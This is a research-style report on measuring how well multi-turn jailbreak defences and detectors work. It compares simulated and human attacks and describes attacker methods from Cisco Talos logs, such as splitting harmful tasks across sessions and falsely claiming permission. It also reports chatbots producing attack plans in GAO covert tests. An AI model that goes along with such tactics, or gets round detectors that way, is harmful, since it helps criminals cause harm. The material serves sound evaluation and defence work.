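A small study can disprove a claim that a defence stops every attack, because one confirmed success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of ASR comparisons. For example, the three first-turn successes in ADVERSA show that leading models of early 2026 could fail without a long conversation, though they don't show how often this happens.

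A pilot can also find faults in the test itself before the full study. The trial runs for ADVERSA showed that the attacker lost its objective in long conversations. A 6,000-conversation study with that fault would have produced a precise but misleading ASR. The 15-conversation run that followed took 65 minutes and showed that the attacker still sometimes refused, and that two of about 336 judge verdicts were cut off, though their scores were recoverable. These findings are useful to other researchers even without a confidence interval. Temporal Context Awareness makes a smaller contribution of this kind, with a published formula and code that others can test.

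A small study can also help plan a larger one. The ADVERSA interval of 11% to 52% is too wide to describe any model, but it narrows down how many conversations the larger study needs. Measuring an ASR to within five percentage points takes about 150 independent conversations if the true rate is 11%, and about 385 if it is near 50% (calculated). A pilot with several conversations per objective could also give a first estimate of ρ, and therefore of the number of objectives needed.

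Small samples can establish large effects too. If 18 of 20 attacks succeed without a detector and 2 of 20 succeed with it, the 95% intervals are 70% to 97% and 3% to 30%. If the attacks are independent and the test is otherwise fair, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Beyer and colleagues also defend small datasets, citing a study that needed only 50 samples to show convincingly that attacks tailored to a model could have very high success rates. They add that strong attacks can require hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so insisting on large samples would exclude researchers with little computing power.

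As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark come with a small, fixed development set alongside the full one. Researchers would use the small set to test ideas quickly and the full set for their main claims. Because everyone would use the same small set, its results would at least be comparable, unlike those from the subsets researchers now choose for themselves. Beyer and colleagues see a risk that reviewers will come to accept results on the small set as sufficient, leaving researchers little reason to run the full test.

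## From simulated dialogues to real attackers and ordinary users

Researchers often test multi-turn defences on conversations written by language models, because these are easy to produce in large numbers. Once deployed, a detector has to classify conversations with real people. Real attackers may be easier or harder to recognise than simulated ones, and real users with harmless questions may set off more false alarms.

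### What the 2024 comparison with human attackers showed

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people try to get past recent defences over several turns. The human attackers reached an attack success rate (ASR) of over 70% on 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Automated attacks that used a single message had ASRs below 10% against the same defences. The researchers published a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 537 jailbreaks and 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 messages per jailbreak (calculated).

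This is good evidence that a low ASR against automated single-message attacks is a poor guide to safety against determined people. It doesn't show why the people did so much better, because the attackers and the number of turns both changed.

| | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | ASR below 10% | Not compared |
| Human attacker | Not compared | ASR above 70% |

The people may have succeeded because they were more inventive than the software, had more turns, had more attempts, or any combination of these. Li and colleagues partly allowed for the extra attempts by adding a combined automated attack, which counted as successful if any of six methods worked. But someone who can read each reply and reword a request may get more than six chances in one conversation.

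Automated attackers can now attack over several turns. In MT-JailBench, the strongest attacker achieved 67.3% of its objectives against GPT-4o within ten exchanges, even when three judges had to agree on each success. A high ASR in a multi-turn test therefore no longer requires a human attacker. The two studies used different targets, budgets and judges, so their results don't show that simulated attackers are now as good as people.

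MHJ is still a useful record of what people write, but a selective one. It contains jailbreaks rather than a random sample of attempts, and the researchers removed any that might contain sensitive information before publication. The attacks also date from 2024. When Zhang and colleagues used some of these messages in the Conf-Guard study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its normal refusals gave a harmful reply in only about half of the conversations (calculated from the published rates). The original attackers could probably have done better against Gemini, because they would have adapted their messages to its replies.

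### One detection method on three sources of conversations

The Conf-Guard study allows a more direct comparison between simulated and human conversations. In two of its datasets, a language model wrote both the attacks and the harmless users' messages. In another, Zhang and colleagues took the attacks from MHJ and the harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT.

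The table shows the ASR of the best version of Conf-Guard, which combines the WildGuard classifier with a measure of how unusual a reply is. In all three datasets, the target had instructions to comply on the last turn of an attack.

| Source of the conversations | 1% FRR | 5% FRR | 10% FRR | 15% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and harmless users simulated by GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
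| Attacks and harmless users simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Human attacks and real users | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |

At a 5% false refusal rate (FRR), the method let through nearly four times as large a share of human attacks as of Gemini attacks, and 14 times as large a share as of GPT attacks. The human test set is small, with 89 attacks and 89 harmless conversations, compared with 208 of each in the simulated sets. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because the 95% interval for the share let through is 37% to 57% for human attacks, compared with 9% to 18% for Gemini and 2% to 7% for GPT (calculated).

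At 5% FRR, a provider relying on Conf-Guard's guarantee could promise to block only 44.5% of attacks in the human data, compared with 97.0% and 85.5% in the simulated sets.

The source of the conversations can also change which detector looks better. On the Gemini data, the HarmBench classifier let through 19.7% of attacks at 5% FRR, and Llama Guard 3, reading single turns, let through 47.6%. On the human data, the HarmBench classifier let through 87.6% and Llama Guard 3 68.5%, so a company that chose between them using the simulated test would have picked the one that did worse on the human data.

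Conf-Guard's results were better when the target had its normal refusals. At 5% FRR, the ASR was 19.8% for human attacks, 10.1% for Gemini and 3.8% for GPT. Much of the drop for human attacks came from the target itself, which refused about half of them without the guard.

### Harder attacks or harder users?

The 47.2% does not show that human attacks are harder to recognise, because the harmless users changed too. If real users write more messages that look suspicious, the researchers have to raise the threshold to keep the FRR at 5%. More attacks then stay below the threshold, so the ASR rises even if the attacks are no harder to detect.

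A detector without an adjustable threshold, such as GPT-4.1, avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions for every dataset. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Source of the conversations | Harmless conversations stopped | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated by GPT-4.1 | 0 of 208 (0.0%) | 123 of 208 (59.1%) |
| Simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 208 (0.0%) | 151 of 208 (72.6%) |
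| Human attacks and real users | 12 of 89 (13.5%) | 25 of 89 (28.1%) |

GPT-4.1 missed a much smaller share of the human attacks than of the simulated ones, but it did worse with ordinary users. It stopped 12 of their harmless conversations and none of the 416 simulated harmless ones. The 95% interval for its FRR with real users is 8% to 22% (calculated), so the exact rate is uncertain but the increase is clear.

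An FRR of zero in the simulated tests would have been a very misleading forecast of performance with real people. If one real conversation in 10,000 were an attack, as in the earlier base-rate example, the error rates on the human data would produce about 1,900 false alarms for each attack correctly flagged (calculated).

Conf-Guard may have had the same problem. On the Gemini data, it let through 25.0% of attacks without stopping any harmless test conversations. To reach a similar ASR of 23.6% on the human data, it had to stop 12.4% of the harmless conversations. This result separates the possible causes less clearly than the GPT-4.1 result does, because harder attacks would also lead to more false alarms at the same ASR.

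### How far the human data can be trusted

The human attacks may have been easier for GPT-4.1 to detect because of their subjects, not because people wrote them. MHJ uses objectives from HarmBench, whereas the simulated attacks cover ten everyday topics, including sport and travel, and some of the replies labelled as jailbreaks are mild. In the earlier example about sports rivalries, the first reply labelled as a jailbreak came at turn 2, so GPT-4.1's alarm at turn 5 counts as a miss. The three people who checked a sample of the labels all agreed with one another on only 90.4% of turns.

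The advantage on human attacks also shrank when GPT-4.1 had to judge each message before the target replied. It then missed 47.2% of the human attacks, 51.9% of the GPT attacks and 77.4% of the Gemini attacks. The difference between the human and GPT figures could be due to chance. False refusals hardly changed, with 13.5% for real users and none for simulated ones in both versions of the test.

A larger problem is that the human attacks include replies the attackers never saw. MHJ contains the attackers' messages but not the replies they received, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new ones. An attacker's third message may refer to something that the original chatbot wrote but Gemini did not. The conversation can then become disjointed in a way that the attacker would never have continued, which might make it easier or harder for a detector to recognise than a real attack.

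The new replies could also have helped Conf-Guard's measure of how unusual a reply is. If the WildChat conversations kept their original ChatGPT replies, the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different chatbots, and the measure could pick up differences in writing style unrelated to harm. The ASR of 47.2% might then be too low.

It is also uncertain whether all the conversations treated as harmless really are, because real users sometimes make harmful requests and a filter that selects harmless chats can miss a few. Someone would have to read the 12 conversations that GPT-4.1 stopped to find out whether all of them were false alarms.

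### How simulated users differ from people

The instructions for the simulated harmless users help explain why those users caused so few false alarms. Zhang and colleagues told the language model playing them to ask clear, concise questions and never to repeat or paraphrase an earlier message.

Real people also ask chatbots to write violent fiction, paste in other people's abusive emails, and make jokes in bad taste. They often repeat a question when the answer is unhelpful. Testing a detector only on polite requests for information covers none of these cases. In Qiu and Li's replay test, all the false alarms came from harmless conversations that contained harmful or toxic words.

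This fits the earlier findings that simulated users are too cooperative and uniform, and that tidy synthetic chats make a detector look better than it is. The GPT-4.1 result adds an estimate of how large the effect can be for one detector, whose FRR was zero with simulated users but probably at least 8% with real ones.

The attackers in the Conf-Guard study had artificial instructions too. Each had a fixed number of turns and had to make a jailbreak attempt on the last one. Like the harmless users, they were told never to repeat or paraphrase a message, although rewording a refused request is one of the most obvious things a person would try. Real attackers can stop when they have what they want, come back the next day, or give up.

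These rules made the dataset more varied and easier to label, but they limit what can be learned from it. A detector that looks for repeated requests would find none in these attacks, and might seem useless even if it worked well against human attackers. A detector that relies on an obvious escalation at the end would do better on this dataset than against human attackers.

### Strategies that the detector had not met

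Real attackers also use methods that were not available when a provider set its threshold. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by calibrating Conf-Guard on ten of their 13 attack strategies and testing it only on the other three, all of which approach the objective gradually. They ran the test on the compliant Gemini dataset with each of their classifiers.

The guarantee usually held. One of the failures was with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that reads only users' messages. The researchers conclude that the method can be quite robust to such changes.

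This is encouraging, but the change was fairly small. The same language model wrote the attacks for calibration and for testing, on the same ten topics and against the same target. Some of the ten calibration strategies also divide a request over several turns, so the new ones were not entirely different. A criminal who invents a method to get past the detector would be a much harder test.

The study calibrated Conf-Guard separately for each dataset, using that dataset's own attacks and harmless reference conversations. The ASR of 47.2% therefore comes from a detector calibrated with the help of 178 human attacks. A provider with only simulated attacks would have had to set the threshold without them. Researchers could use the study's data for a tougher experiment by calibrating Conf-Guard on the simulated attacks and then running it on the human ones with the threshold unchanged.

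### What real attackers' logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompts written by attackers. Talos is the threat research group of Cisco, the company behind the comparison of 15 closed models. The prompts came from logs on the computers of people Talos had identified as threat actors, who were using AI coding assistants including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Talos found no sophisticated encoding or evasion and concluded that the assistants' safeguards had given little protection.

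The most common methods were simple. Attackers split a harmful project into small tasks across several sessions and files, claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the work as a security exercise. In many cases, the assistant accepted the claim without checking it.

False claims of permission are hard to detect from text alone, because a security consultant who has permission and a criminal who lies about it can send exactly the same messages. If a detector stops 90% of the criminals who send such messages, it will also stop 90% of the consultants who send them. Better training can't separate the two groups. The provider would need other evidence, such as proof that the user controls the system.

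A test can easily miss this problem. If every conversation that includes a claim of permission is an attack, a detector can score well by treating the claim itself as suspicious. The false alarms would appear only if the harmless set included honest people making the same claim.

Splitting a task over several sessions is a problem for the judge as well as the detector. Suppose the bookshop customer opens three chats. In the first, the customer gets the list of five guests, and in the second, the names of the four who return in the sequel. In the third, the customer asks what the doctor is doing these days and learns about the life sentence.

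A detector that reads one conversation at a time will probably miss the attack, because no single chat contains the full pattern. A judge that also reads one chat at a time might count three harmless chats and report an ASR of zero, even though the customer now knows who the murderer is. To measure such an attack, the judge has to assess everything the customer learned across the three chats. The budget also has to allow several sessions, and the detector has to be able to connect them if the provider claims it can.

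Even a detector that links all the sessions of one account would miss what the attacker does on another model. Mascellino describes an operator who abandoned a model with safeguards in the middle of a job and finished it with an uncensored one. A test of the original model might record a successful defence, although the defence did not prevent the harm and may only have delayed it.

Some real attackers are automated too. Oasis Security analysed a toolkit that divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. For this kind of attack, a simulated adversary that coordinates several sessions would be more realistic than a person typing into one chat.

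Talos's logs are valuable because nobody wrote them for a test, but they are not a representative sample of misuse. Attackers who leave recoverable logs on their computers may be less careful than others, which could explain the lack of sophisticated evasion. People who gave up after a few refusals may have left few traces, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The logs also come from coding assistants, so they are better evidence about cybercrime than about other kinds of harm.

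They are better evidence of what attackers do than of how often attacks succeed. Calculating an ASR would require a list of everything the attackers tried, including objectives they abandoned, and a consistent rule for success. Calculating an FRR would require logs from honest users who make similar requests.

### Tests of deployed systems

Four organisations have recently tested the systems that people actually use, or something close to them. Their results are in different units.

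The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, published covert tests of four chatbots in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FAR.AI measured the cost of breaking a model's safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan reports how often such attempts succeed. It also runs public contests for attackers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

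| Test | Source of the attacks | Main result | Does the main result include harmless requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Investigators working covertly | Whether they obtained a feasible plan | No |
| FAR.AI | Testers using the same conditions for each model | Cost of a reliable jailbreak | No |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | Chance of success within one attempt | No |
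| Gray Swan, contest | Members of the public | Successes per message | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Weighted average of refusals and answers | Yes |

### A feasible plan and a reliable jailbreak

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get plans for serious attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots produced information for an attack on people, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours. The investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

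This is a much stronger check than an automated judge's verdict on a reply. The test also covered more of the real system than most studies do. The investigators triggered safeguards such as refusals, the removal of information and account suspensions, but got past them with common techniques. A laboratory test that ends at the first block would have counted the defence as successful in some of these attempts.

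All four attempts succeeded, producing one plan from each chatbot. This shows that all four chatbots could fail, but gives little evidence of how often. A chatbot that fails its only test could still have a true failure rate as low as 5%, by the same reasoning as the earlier calculation for tests with no successes. GAO also did not publish which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the chatbots.

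GAO notes that the information was not new, but that the chatbots could put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, researchers would need to compare the investigators with a similar team working without AI. GAO also points out that the time would depend on the topic and the users' experience.

The FAR.AI test in July 2026 produced better results for two of the four companies. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

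These results don't contradict GAO's. GAO needed one feasible plan from each chatbot, while FAR.AI looked for a jailbreak that worked reliably, and a system can fail occasionally without having a weakness that an attacker can reliably exploit. The tests also took place a few months apart, which is long enough for a company to change its model or filters.

Cost is a useful measure because it accounts for retries. A model that fails once in 100 cheap attempts may be easier to exploit than one that fails once in ten very expensive ones. But a safeguard that costs $300 to beat is more of an obstacle if the attacker has to spend that amount for every harmful answer. If the $300 instead pays for finding a method that then works every time, later answers cost almost nothing.

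For a model that "held", the test shows only that breaking it would take more than the testers spent or more skill than they had, so the result is censored, like an attack that reaches the turn cap. If the testers used the FAR.AI judge that missed 23.6% of successful replies in the earlier check, some models may have seemed more expensive to break than they were.

### The chance of success per attempt

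Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. Each figure covers both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so it doesn't separately measure how well the safeguards work in long conversations.

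A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker with time to spare is unlikely to stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at a rate of 1.4% per attempt, and a 95% chance at 5.7% (calculated).

The rate can be converted into a cost in the same way. If each attempt cost $1, the first success would cost about $71 on average at a rate of 1.4% and $18 at 5.7%. An attacker could therefore get an occasional success for less than $300 against a model that still passes a test requiring a reliable jailbreak.

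Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 shows how much results depend on the attacker. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants (26%) had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each (calculated). If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some participants probably tried only a few times, but the difference between 26% and 94% also suggests that a minority were much more skilled than the rest. Talos similarly concluded from its logs that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could add.

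An average over all attackers can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 attackers never succeed and the other ten always do. The average attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, but a provider that expects each attacker to succeed 10% of the time would be wrong about both groups. The provider needs little further defence against the 90 who never succeed, and a detector that stops only them would prevent no successful attacks.

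The contest counts every user message as an attempt, so its overall success rate of 2.8% can't be compared directly with an ASR over conversations or objectives. A jailbreak that takes five messages and works every time has a success rate of only 20% per message. If every conversation had five messages and at most one success, the contest's 2.8% would correspond to 14% per conversation (calculated).

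The contestants also differ from typical criminals. They chose to take part, and Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes across its contests. They sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, or 105 a day (calculated from the published totals), which suggests that some of them used software. The contest is a good way to find weaknesses that a small team would miss, but its success rate does not predict how often real attacks on a public chatbot will work.

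### Adding the ordinary user

A company could improve its results in all of these tests by making its chatbot refuse more. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this in the index it launched on 1 December 2026. The index tests each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same types of harm. It then averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the first.

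Related harmless requests are a good choice because they are the most likely to cause a false refusal. A chatbot that refuses every question about poisons would do badly on this test, even if it answered every question about holidays. For the same reason, we can't treat the result as the FRR for ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with such subjects.

A combined score also hides how a model achieved it. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as answers. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80%, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. The first would refuse four times as many harmless requests, while the second would let through two and a half times as many harmful ones. A provider would need both rates to choose between them.

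The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so the correct answer is clearer and judges disagree less. But this leaves out much of the difficulty in Talos's logs, where the same request could come from a criminal or from someone with permission. Artificial Analysis plans to add more ambiguous harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

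The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. This reasonably reflects what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. But the score is a poor guide for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own detector, because it doesn't include the protection the detector would add or the harmless requests the detector would block.
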